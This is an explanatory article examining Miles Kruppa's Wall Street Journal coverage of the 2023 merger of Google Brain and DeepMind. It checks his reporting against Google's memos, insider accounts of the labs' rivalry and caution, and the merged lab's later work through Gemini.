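# Miles Kruppa's Reporting on the 2023 Merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

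## Google's two AI laboratories before the merger

On 20 April 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced the merger of its two main artificial intelligence laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain was a research team inside Google, in Mountain View, California. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought in 2014 and that had largely run itself since. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis became head of the merged unit, Google DeepMind. Miles Kruppa, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, covered the merger that day. The month before, he and a colleague, Sam Schechner, had written about how Google came to be chasing a rival's chatbot after doing much of the early research behind modern AI.

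Kruppa reported on the merger the day Google announced it, when a reporter could know only so much about the company's reasons. Kruppa's account can now be checked against the memos Google published that day, later accounts from people who worked in the two laboratories, and the merged laboratory's more than three years of work.

### Kruppa's beat

Kruppa was a financial journalist before he covered Google. After earning an English degree from Rice University in 2016, he covered hedge funds for the magazine Absolute Return. In July 2019 he moved to the San Francisco bureau of the Financial Times to write about venture capital, according to *Financial Times hires Kruppa for VC beat* (Graham, 2019). He joined the Journal in June 2022, where he covered Google and Alphabet, according to *The Information hires Kruppa to cover AI* (Roush, 2025).

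Kruppa had covered Google for about five months when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and for about ten when Google merged the two laboratories. He knew Silicon Valley finance, but he had not covered Google while the laboratories were developing side by side. He would have relied on documents and on people who had been there for that history.

He left the Journal in April 2025 for the technology news site The Information where, according to his author page, he covered big AI investors, including private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds. The Economist then hired him as a technology correspondent from 5 October 2026 (Roush, 2026, *The Economist hires Kruppa as tech correspondent*). His time on the Google beat ended about two years after the merger, and most of the evidence on how the merged laboratory turned out comes from other people.

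### Google Brain

Google Brain began in 2011 at Google X, the company's workshop for experimental projects, as a collaboration between the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. They worked on deep learning, which trains neural networks (programs built from many layers of simple numerical units) to find patterns in data without hand-written rules. In 2012 the team trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognize cats without being told which images contained them. On John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Dean's demonstration as his first experience of "feeling the AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

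The team later became part of Google Research, the company's wider research division, and its work tended to go into Google's existing products. Its 2016 translation system made 60% fewer errors than the phrase-by-phrase method it replaced. Google released TensorFlow, the team's software for building neural networks, free to the public in 2015.

Brain's most consequential result came in 2017, when researchers from Brain and elsewhere in Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. This neural-network design takes in the words of a passage together and calculates, for each word, how much the others affect it. Because these calculations can run in parallel on many chips, developers could train transformers on far more text than earlier designs allowed. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a transformer, and GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".

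The training has two stages, as a speaker explained on a podcast from GV (2023), Google's venture-capital arm. Developers first produce a large language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word across a huge body of text. Nobody needs to label the text, so nearly the whole internet can serve as training material. Developers then adjust how the model responds by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others, which turns a text predictor into something a stranger can hold a conversation with.

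Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Google put the transformer to use right away, disputing the common account that the company invented it and then neglected it. He said the research team had been trying to improve translation, and that Google quickly used transformers in Search through the language models BERT and MUM, which produced some of the largest gains in search quality of the period. He has an obvious interest in that version, but Google had already put its research into a product with the 2016 translation system, a year before the transformer existed. This use of research helps explain what came later, because users who got better search results had no way of knowing that a language model was behind them.

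### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. According to The Next Web, Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and had co-created the video game *Theme Park* at 17. He later took degrees in computer science and cognitive neuroscience. The founders wanted to build a general-purpose AI. Many people then regarded the idea as "farfetched science fiction", Hassabis recalled in a memo to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023).

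DeepMind started with games. Its main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Its early systems learned Atari games such as *Breakout* and *Pong* using only the pixels on the screen as input. AlphaGo applied the method to Go, a board game with too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. One neural network proposed promising moves, a second estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

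The laboratory then turned to biology. Its AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, a problem molecular biologists had worked on for decades. At an international prediction contest in 2018, it gave the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 proteins. Two years later it was comparable to laboratory measurement in accuracy. In July 2022 DeepMind announced that it would release more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every known protein.

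When Pichai announced the merger, in a memo that Google posted on its blog, he listed both groups' achievements together. None was a product that the public would have asked for by name. The two groups had spent the decade on different kinds of work. Brain's entries are mostly methods for handling language and tools for other engineers: the transformer, TensorFlow, and word2vec, a technique for representing words as numbers. DeepMind's best-known entries are finished systems that each solved one hard problem.

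### What Google paid

Google has never been open about the price it paid for DeepMind, and published figures differ by more than half. On 27 January 2014 a Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to the news agency Agence France-Presse but declined to say more. The agency's story, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of a price between $400 million and $500 million. Kruppa's April 2023 story put the price at about $500 million, as did Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. The Next Web reported £400 million, and a book excerpt published in 2026 gives $650 million.

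Exchange rates probably explain part of the spread. A pound was worth roughly $1.65 in January 2014, so £400 million was then about $660 million, close to the book's rounded figure. By April 2023 the pound had fallen to about $1.24, which made the same £400 million worth almost exactly $500 million. Kruppa may have converted the sterling price at the 2023 rate, or he may have used the top of the range from 2014, which other outlets had been repeating for nine years. Google has not disclosed whether the price was near $500 million or near $650 million, but Kruppa's account of the merger does not depend on the answer.

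After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory stayed in London under its founders. Silicon UK placed it among Alphabet's "other bets", the group's name for ventures outside the main Google business, while Brain sat within Google itself, close to the teams that ran Search and Translate. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence. Until the 2023 merger, Google's parent company therefore had two leading AI laboratories, with separate managers and headquarters eight time zones apart.

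### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could type a question into it and get a fluent answer, and the obvious worry for Google was that people would ask a chatbot the questions they had been asking its search engine. Less than a month later, Google's management had issued a "code red", according to the World Economic Forum article *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). The Next Web also used the phrase, but qualified it with "reportedly".

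According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, Jeff Dean and other executives at first argued that Google could build something similar to ChatGPT but would run a major "reputational risk" by hurrying. In January 2023 Google told employees to speed up work on a competitor, and they tested one under the name "Apprentice Bard". The same month Hassabis hinted that DeepMind had plans for its own ChatGPT rival. On an earnings call at the start of February, Pichai promised investors that the public would have Google's latest AI "very soon". He announced Bard on 6 February, as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. At that point only a group of "trusted testers" could use it.

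Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release, which is fast for a company of its size. It looked late because it already had what it needed to build a chatbot. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had trained on dialogue well before ChatGPT appeared. Google had also shown the public a restricted version of LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, an app it presented at its developer conference in May 2022. "We exactly even conceived the product," Pichai said of ChatGPT on Cheeky Pint.

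Several explanations have been offered for why OpenAI released a chatbot before Google, and they do not all imply the same remedy. Google was cautious about releasing a chatbot under its own name. LaMDA was also unfinished. Pichai said that Google had no complete version that had gone through the second stage of training, in which human feedback shapes the model's answers. He also thought Google had missed a signal that OpenAI could see through its work with the code-hosting site GitHub, where the improvement from one model to the next was clearer in computer code than in ordinary prose. Google's researchers had also focused on other work, with Brain improving existing products and DeepMind working on science and games. The Next Web called DeepMind's commercial impact "less conspicuous" than its research.

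If Google's problem was caution, a merger would not fix it, since much the same people would decide what to release. A merger was the natural answer if the problem was that Google had split its researchers and computing power between two groups, each with its own plans for a chatbot. The events of January 2023 fit this second explanation but are weak evidence for it, because having two teams work on similar products for a few weeks in a crisis may have been either wasteful or a sensible hedge.

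It is also unclear how far behind Google was in the underlying research, as opposed to the product. Collison asked Pichai what investors had misunderstood when they doubted Google as late as mid-2025. Pichai answered that the company had been "behind in terms of frontier LLM models" but had "all the capabilities internally". He did not say when the gap opened. His admission still carries some weight because he had the most reason to deny that Google was behind.

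Kruppa was reporting on this question in the weeks before the merger. In March 2023, he and Schechner wrote that ChatGPT had "piggybacked on early AI advances made at Google itself", a line quoted in the Pixel Envy blog post *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. By then Microsoft had announced that it would build ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, Bing, bringing the competition to the business that funds most of Google's work. Kruppa also appeared on The Wall Street Journal's podcast, in an episode titled *Why Google Is Behind in the AI Race*.

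On 21 March Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and Britain. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, with newer and more capable models to follow, according to Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023). Thirty days later Alphabet announced that it would combine Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory.

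## Kruppa's story of 20 April 2023 and Google's own memos

The Journal ran Kruppa's story on Thursday, 20 April, under the headline "Alphabet's Google Combines AI Research Units Brain and DeepMind". Kruppa opened by calling the merger a major reshuffling as technology companies competed for leadership in AI. The full article is behind the Journal's paywall, so readers elsewhere mostly saw the opening and subheading that news indexes carried. Techmeme, which lists each day's technology news, wrote its own headline for the story. Its entry for Kruppa (2023), *Google announces Google DeepMind*, includes the Journal's subheading, "Search giant merges AI resources to accelerate progress in technology that is reshaping business".

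The subheading and the opening give different reasons for the merger. The subheading's "accelerate progress" is almost exactly Pichai's phrase from that day, so it repeats the company's explanation. Editors usually write subheadings, so the wording may not be Kruppa's. The opening cites the competition for leadership, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a competitor in his memo to staff about the merger.

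### The reasons Google gave

Pichai began his memo, which Google posted on its blog the same day, by recalling that Google had been an "AI-first company" since 2016. He listed products that AI had improved, from Search and Gmail to the camera in Pixel phones. He argued for the merger in one sentence, saying that putting the two groups' talent into "one focused team", backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate" the company's progress.

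Pichai did not explain why one team should be faster than two. The most likely reason is that training a large model occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and two laboratories that each train their own must split the supply. A single laboratory can put most of its chips and its best engineers on one model, but the company then has no other design to fall back on if that model disappoints.

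Hassabis gave a further reason in his own memo, which Google DeepMind published. He wrote that building more general AI required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution", and that the company needed "to simplify the way we make decisions". This was the closest either man came to criticizing the old arrangement. It implies that decision-making had been complicated, though Hassabis gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong or taken too long.

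He also wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", so the announcement formalized something already under way. Alphabet had also told investors in February 2023 that it would stop reporting DeepMind among its "other bets" and count it in corporate costs instead, because other Alphabet businesses were starting to use DeepMind's technology. This detail comes from *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, by Bloomberg's reporters Alba and Love (2023), and was in neither memo.

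Pichai and Hassabis described the new laboratory's purpose differently. Pichai wanted research that would "help power the next generation of our products and services". Hassabis wrote about AGI, which he expected to help bring about one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history, and he presented the merger as a way to "get to that future faster". He also promised products, in close collaboration with Google's product teams. This was a change for DeepMind. According to Alba and Love, people inside the company had typically seen it as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products.

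### Who got which job

The memos named six people with new or enlarged roles.

| Person | Role after the merger |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind, leading development of Google's most capable general AI systems |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai |
| James Manyika | Head of Google Research, in addition to his existing Technology & Society teams |
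| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Leader of Google DeepMind's new Scientific Board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Member of the research leadership team, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice president of product, on Hassabis's leadership team |

Most of the authority went to people from DeepMind. Ghahramani, who had led Brain, now reported to Kavukcuoglu, who came from DeepMind. The Scientific Board, with representatives from across the merged groups, was to oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Hassabis said he would decide its membership over the following days with Kavukcuoglu, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Dean and Ghahramani from Brain.

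Accounts of Dean's new position differ. Pichai called it an "elevated role", and Newsio's *Read the internal memo Alphabet sent in merging A.I.-focused groups* (2023), a copy of CNBC's report, described it as a promotion, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Dean was leaving management. Pichai put him in charge of Google's "most critical and strategic technical projects" in AI. The first was to be a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Google later released them as Gemini.

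On paper, Hassabis ran the laboratory, while Dean ran its most important project and reported to Pichai. The memos therefore did not establish the single chain of command that "a single, focused unit" suggests, which is odd for a merger meant to simplify decisions. The arrangement may still have worked well enough, since Pichai wrote that Dean would work "alongside" Hassabis, and a company combining two proud research groups has good reasons to give each leader a substantial role. It lasted a little over three years. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and Dean's departure from Google came in the same shake-up, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

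Google Research kept nearly all of its other work after Brain left. Pichai listed its remaining fields, which included the theory of algorithms, quantum computing, responsible AI, health, climate, privacy and security. Outsiders easily confused Brain with Google Research, the division it had belonged to, and Reuters had to correct its first report, which had named Google Research as the group merging with DeepMind.

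Alphabet already owned both laboratories, so there was no price to announce and no deal for shareholders to approve. In their memos, neither Pichai nor Hassabis gave the number of people involved, said where Brain's staff would work, or named any project that would stop. The last omission matters because a merger saves computing power only if the company cancels some work. Hassabis acknowledged that staff would have "lots of questions", promised clarity as rapidly as possible and pointed them to a company meeting the next day.

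### Competition, catching up and panic

Neither memo mentions OpenAI, ChatGPT, Microsoft or Bard, which Google had opened to the public a month earlier. Pichai wrote that the pace of progress was "faster than ever before", and Hassabis that AI was "advancing exponentially", but neither said who was ahead.

The competition in Kruppa's opening is therefore his own framing, and a reasonable one, because Google's management had spent the winter responding to ChatGPT. Google's executives had an obvious motive to leave OpenAI out of a memo they meant to publish, since naming it would have conceded that it was ahead. Pichai came close to conceding this three years later, when he said on Cheeky Pint that Google had been behind on frontier language models.

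Almost every outlet mentioned the competition, but their claims varied in strength. Kruppa's opening described companies competing for leadership and did not say who was winning. Alba and Love called the merger Google's "latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race", which suggests that Google was at risk of falling behind but does not say that it already had. Newsio's copy of the CNBC report said the "battle for AI" was heating up. The Next Web wrote that the merger came at "a turbulent time" for Google's AI efforts. Gizmodo's *Call Me ‘DeepBrain’* was harsher, calling the company's AI development "sputtering" and presenting the merger as the end of a rivalry between the two laboratories.

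Ars Technica made the strongest claim. Its headline, which Braun (2023) shared on social media, was "Google's AI panic forces merger of rival divisions, DeepMind and Brain", and its subheading added that the two groups "reportedly don't get along". Reuters gave no motive in Malik's *Google to combine AI research units Google Brain, DeepMind*, a one-sentence report announcing the new unit.

Headlines are a poor guide to what a reporter concluded. Fortune published the Bloomberg story by Alba and Love under a headline that began "Playing catch up in A.I.", which presents Google as already behind. Advisor Perspectives ran the same text as *Google Merges DeepMind, Brain Research Units as AI Race Intensifies* (2023), which doesn't indicate whether Google was ahead or behind. Alba and Love made neither headline's claim in their opening sentence. Ars Technica's "panic" calls for the same caution,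 because a headline writer may have chosen the word.

These descriptions also need different evidence. Anyone following the news in April 2023 could see that technology companies were competing over AI. To say that Google was falling behind, a reporter had to compare products. That comparison was unfavorable to Google, because ChatGPT had been open to the public since November, while Bard was still limited to some users in two countries. "Panic" is a claim about the state of mind of Google's executives, and the reported "code red" of December 2022 is the best public support for it. The months of coordination that Hassabis described, and the accounting change in February, are evidence against a snap decision. They don't rule out alarm, since both may have begun after ChatGPT appeared, and executives can make plans while alarmed.

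Kruppa's opening is among the easiest of these versions to defend, but also one of the less informative. A reporter could have written that technology companies were competing for leadership in AI about nearly any reorganization in the industry that spring. Bloomberg had more news of its own that day, with the accounting change and its sources' account of Dean's new job. Kruppa's opening added a sense of scale and a context that Google had left out of its announcement, and both have held up.

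### Whether the merger was good for the public

Most of the coverage was about whether the merger would help Google, but Jeremy Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, objected that it might be bad for the public.

Pichai and Hassabis both repeatedly promised safety and responsibility in their memos. Pichai used "responsible" or "responsibly" five times in a short text, writing that the unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis promised to proceed "in a bold and responsible way". But neither man described how Google would ensure this, such as a test that a model must pass before release or a person with the power to stop one. Pichai mentioned responsible AI as a field of work only once, in his list of what would stay with Google Research under Manyika. That placed it outside the laboratory that would build the models, although Dean's role covered both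 organizations.

Readers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI noticed the gap at once. In the LessWrong discussion *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, one commenter asked what would happen to DeepMind's safety team, and whether the merger would leave it "neutered or siloed", and complained that DeepMind's announcement didn't mention AI safety. That is slightly unfair to Hassabis, who wrote "safely and responsibly" but didn't mention the safety team or its research. Another commenter joked that repeating "safe and responsible" often enough would protect Google from an antitrust suit.

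A similar thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain* (2023), contained a better argument. One commenter contrasted Hassabis's phrases about safety with his emphasis on "faster" and "accelerate", and was unsure how much he cared about safety. The commenter admitted that it is hard to learn much from "PR-speak", and added that anyone might reasonably want to run a laboratory that was going to exist anyway. Greg Colbourn partly agreed, but replied that at some point a person at the top has to "turn their steering wheel". He wanted AI leaders to quit publicly if they said they were worried.

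They disagreed about how much one laboratory's choices matter. If other companies will build powerful AI at about the same time whatever Google does, slowing down does little for the public, and it is better to have a careful person in charge. If each large laboratory's speed pushes the others to hurry, a merger intended to make Google faster adds to the danger, however careful its chief executive is. Hassabis's memo fits the first view better, but he did not argue for that view. He treated speed and safety as compatible and did not elaborate.

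A merger could help with safety because a single laboratory can apply the same checks to every model it builds. But it also removes a second group of researchers who might have disagreed about what was fit to release. Nothing in the memos shows which effect would be larger.

The public could also lose research that isn't tied to a product. DeepMind released its protein structures when it had little responsibility for Google's products, but after April 2023 it had to supply those products. Hassabis listed advancing science among the new unit's aims, but neither he nor Pichai set aside staff or computing power for it.

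## Accounts from inside Google of caution, rivalry and control

The month before the merger, Kruppa and Schechner described in the Journal how Google lost its lead in chatbots. Their article, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, tells of two researchers who built a chatbot at Google years before ChatGPT, could not get permission to release it, and quit. The article also ran on Fox Business, and Pixel Envy quotes from it under both reporters' names.

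### The chatbot Google would not release

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018 and called it Meena. Google described it in a 2020 research paper, reporting that Meena had learned from 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Noam Shazeer, a Brain engineer who had helped develop the transformer, joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, which powered the first version of Bard.

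The researchers asked to give outsiders limited access to LaMDA, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. They also tried to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but Google's executives would not let the public try it. At least once, the executives said it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those standards in 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on a military drone project.

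Kruppa and Schechner traced this caution to years of controversy. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her after a dispute over her paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In 2022 the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had published his conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference, then decided against it as his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google presented the restricted AI Test Kitchen app at that conference, so he presumably meant a wider release.

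By then De Freitas and Shazeer had gone. Pichai had asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates.

Kruppa and Schechner had one important named source, Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. He said Google's leaders had rejected even a limited release because the program fell short of the company's AI principles. The reporters relied on unnamed sources for Pichai's appeal to the two researchers and for the Assistant experiments. Such sources can be good witnesses to a meeting they attended or a remark they heard, and a company can deny a specific event that did not happen. Google's spokesman instead confirmed the main point, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases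 "for various reasons". He defended the decision by saying that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed, but Shazeer had already said in a video that they decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He has also described the refusals as a large company weighing what it could lose against what it could gain.

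### Safety or the search business

Google's reasons for refusing are harder to establish. Its executives cited safety and fairness, but Kruppa and Schechner's sources said the executives also worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which supplied most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Soon after ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a staff meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. According to a news report excerpted on the technology forum Slashdot, Pichai and Dean replied that Google had similar capabilities but would suffer more from a mistake, because people have to trust its answers.

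At a federal antitrust trial in October 2023, Google executives testified that the company had tried to be slow and cautious because the technology was dangerous (Alba and Nylen, 2023). The Justice Department argued that Google had been far ahead and held its technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly. It cited how quickly Google released AI tools once Microsoft entered the market.

That speed suggests that Google could have released something earlier. It is weak evidence of why Google waited, because a company worried about harmful answers might also release a product once a competitor had. Google's executives had a legal interest in playing down the company's position in AI, and the Justice Department had an interest in playing it up. Worry about harmful answers is also hard to separate from a wish to protect the search business, because a chatbot that gave people dangerous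 advice would have hurt that business too.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin eventually conceded at a conference that the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications. The Journal included his remark in a 2024 story on Shazeer's return to Google, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Brin had played a key part in getting Shazeer back. Google paid Character about $2.7 billion, officially to license its technology, according to the Journal's opening paragraphs in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*. The figure came from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. Shazeer left again in June 2026 for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

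### What the refusals had to do with the merger

Kruppa and Schechner's article is weak evidence that Google needed to merge its laboratories. They mention DeepMind only briefly, as a company Google bought, and none of the people they quote blames the delay on having two research groups. The LaMDA team had a working chatbot but could not get permission to release it. Combining Brain with DeepMind in 2020 would not have changed that, because executives above the researchers made the decision.

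The article's account of the merger makes more sense if Google changed its mind about risk before it reorganized. By March 2023 the company was telling the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. In a separate Bloomberg story, excerpted in The Week's *AI*, a roundup of press coverage from that spring, Alba and Love wrote that Google's leadership "changed its appetite for risk" in December 2022. The head of its responsible-innovation group then overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard could cause harm.

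The order of events suggests that splitting chips and researchers between two laboratories became a more serious problem once Google was willing to release chatbots and needed better models. Kruppa and Schechner did not report this, but it would explain why Google merged the laboratories in 2023 and not in 2020, when it was turning down requests to release Meena.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

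DeepMind's leaders asked for more independence from Google while the LaMDA team was seeking permission to release its chatbot. They had wanted this from the beginning. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*.

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Journal that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. The lab's founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone.

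DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, so many people could have confirmed that part of Olson's story. Far fewer would have known what the founders proposed, and Olson attributed those details to people familiar with the plans. DeepMind's spokesperson did not dispute them, and told The Verge that the laboratory had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had "operational autonomy".

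The Journal also interviewed Olson about the story in a podcast episode, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021). Both the podcast and The Verge's article rest on Olson's reporting, so neither independently confirms it. The Verge added DeepMind's response, which is the best support for the claim that there had been negotiations.

Olson reported that DeepMind would lose further control, with a board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" overseeing the ethics of its future work. Google had promised an ethics board when it bought the laboratory, but never made clear who sat on that board or what it could do.

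In the merger, DeepMind's chief executive and several of its senior people took charge of Google's main AI research, which looks like a victory over Brain. But DeepMind also gave up much of the independence its founders had spent years trying to extend. *Inside Google's AI culture clash*, published in The Verge two weeks after the announcement, quoted a DeepMind researcher's joke on Twitter that DeepMind "may be the only company to ever be acquired by Google twice".

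### Two ways of doing research

The Verge described Brain under Dean as "bottom-up", with wide freedom for researchers to follow their own interests and publish the results, and DeepMind as "top-down". At DeepMind, Hassabis set up teams to work on particular problems, and researchers complained about the layers of approval needed to submit a paper. This fits the laboratories' reputations, Brain's for general-purpose methods and DeepMind's for large, directed projects.

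Less evidence is available on how much the two groups disliked each other. The Verge reported that some Google employees had privately complained that DeepMind cared more about marketing and hype than about breakthroughs like the transformer. Ron Amadeo of Ars Technica wrote that the groups "seldom collaborated or shared computer code" and had built up "years of intense rivalry". The Week printed those words directly after a passage from Kruppa, so readers could mistake them for his. In that passage, Kruppa said that Google had led in AI for years, while DeepMind's breakthroughs had mostly been in the life sciences.

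Amadeo's claim about code is easier to check than the claim of "intense rivalry", because engineers would know whether they could use the other laboratory's code. "Intense rivalry" is a judgment about hundreds of people, and employees who had clashed with the other group would probably give a harsher account than those who had never dealt with it.

The merger's timing shocked staff on both sides, according to The Verge. Some senior people had heard that it was probably still at least several months away. This is consistent with Hassabis's statement that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating for months, because they may have told very few people. The surprised senior staff may not have known whether Google had brought the date forward or simply kept it secret.

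Brian Kihoon Lee, a senior Brain researcher, criticized the merger on the record. The Verge quoted his view that "both Brain and DeepMind lose" and his prediction that projects would be canceled and staff would be reassigned or leave. Google had recently laid him off, which gave him a reason for resentment and the freedom to speak. He knew how Brain worked, but he was predicting the results of a reorganization he would not see from the inside.

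A year later Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees and found that the merger had left staff frustrated, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. That is a good number of sources for a news story, but it is not a survey, since unhappy employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

### Dean's new job

Two people, unnamed because they were not authorized to discuss internal matters, told Bloomberg that Dean would leave management and no longer oversee large teams, according to the text carried by Advisor Perspectives. Google presented the change as a step up. Pichai wrote that Dean would help "set the future direction of our AI research", in a passage quoted by The Next Web.

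The two versions are mostly compatible. Pichai did not say how many people Dean would manage, but he split the groups Dean had been leading between Hassabis, who took over the Brain researchers, and Manyika, who took over the rest of Google Research. Google's announcement thus supports what Bloomberg's sources said about Dean's teams.

The account from two people who knew about the reorganization does not settle whether Dean had lost out. That depends on what he wanted, which they would not necessarily have known. Some scientists would be glad to stop managing a large division and work on the company's most ambitious model, while others would see the change as a demotion despite the good title.

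### Brin in Mountain View, Hassabis in London

Kruppa covered the merged laboratory again in July 2023. *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (Kruppa and Seetharaman, 2023) reported that Brin was coming to the Mountain View offices three or four days a week, after years of focusing mostly on other interests. He sat with AI researchers, held weekly discussions of new papers and worked closely with a group building Gemini. He and the group discussed technical details such as loss curves, which track how a model's errors change during training. Brin also intervened in the hiring of sought-after researchers.

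Kruppa and Seetharaman called the London office "a de facto power center" because Hassabis and many of his executives worked there. Some researchers found Brin's presence helpful during the transition and took his interest as an endorsement of their work. The reporters did not say outright that staff in California felt sidelined, but they placed the two points side by side, and having a co-founder nearby would have been some reassurance to a team whose new boss was in London.

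Many employees could have seen Brin at the office, so this story was fairly easy to verify. The New York Times had already reported that Google's founders were attending product reviews. Google said that Brin had no new formal role beyond co-founder and board member, and his spokeswoman did not respond. Current and former employees also gave unflattering details, saying that he had needed to catch up with recent research and had not contributed much to coding projects.

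Three years later, Nolan (2026) interviewed DeepMind engineers for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They said that London's advantage had not lasted and that power was moving to Mountain View. Google denied that power was moving there.

### Hassabis's reported frustration

The merger gave Hassabis a larger laboratory but also made him responsible for products. The Information reported that he was "deeply frustrated" with Google's focus on commercial AI and had considered leaving before the merger. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* summarizes the report, which appeared after OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora. Hassabis told a colleague that Google might find it hard to catch up with Sora, and he made organizational changes to give pure research more weight again.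 Kruppa, who later worked for The Information, was still covering Google for the Journal at the time.

This is the hardest of the insider accounts to check because only Hassabis and anyone he confided in could know that he had thought about leaving. A confidant might also have mistaken passing frustration for a serious plan. The Decoder's summary includes no response from Hassabis or Google.

Later reporting gives some support to the account of Hassabis's frustration. When he gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that nobody had forced him out and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive rather than a visionary scientist. This resembles The Information's account, but it concerns his feelings three years after the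 merger, and the two outlets may have shared some sources. It also doesn't show how close he came to quitting in early 2023. If he did seriously consider it, the offer to run all of Google's most advanced AI work may have persuaded him to stay.

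## What the merged laboratory did from 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind released its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, 230 days after the merger. Pichai and Hassabis announced them in *Introducing Gemini* (2023). Google put the middle-sized model, Pro, into Bard and the smallest, Nano, into a Pixel phone. According to Liedtke and O'Brien's *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public* (2023), Google held back the largest, Ultra, until early 2024. Pichai called the models the "first realization of the vision" behind forming Google DeepMind (quoted in ETCentric's *Google Announces the Launch of Gemini, Its Largest AI Model*, 2023).

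Kruppa covered the release for the Journal, under the headline "Google Announces AI System Gemini After Turmoil at Rival OpenAI". OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November and reinstated him within days. As in April, the Journal presented Google's news as part of a contest with other companies. *Google announces Gemini*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, lists Kruppa's story among its references and calls Gemini a "litmus test" after Google's push to release AI products faster. The phrase may be Kruppa's, but the post doesn't indicate which parts came from his story.

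Albergotti (2023) reported in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* that, by Google's count, Gemini beat every other model on 30 of 32 standard tests, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4 had led. GPT-4 had been on sale since March 2023, and Google did not release Gemini Ultra until February 2024, so by Google's own results the merged laboratory had caught up with a model that was almost a year old.

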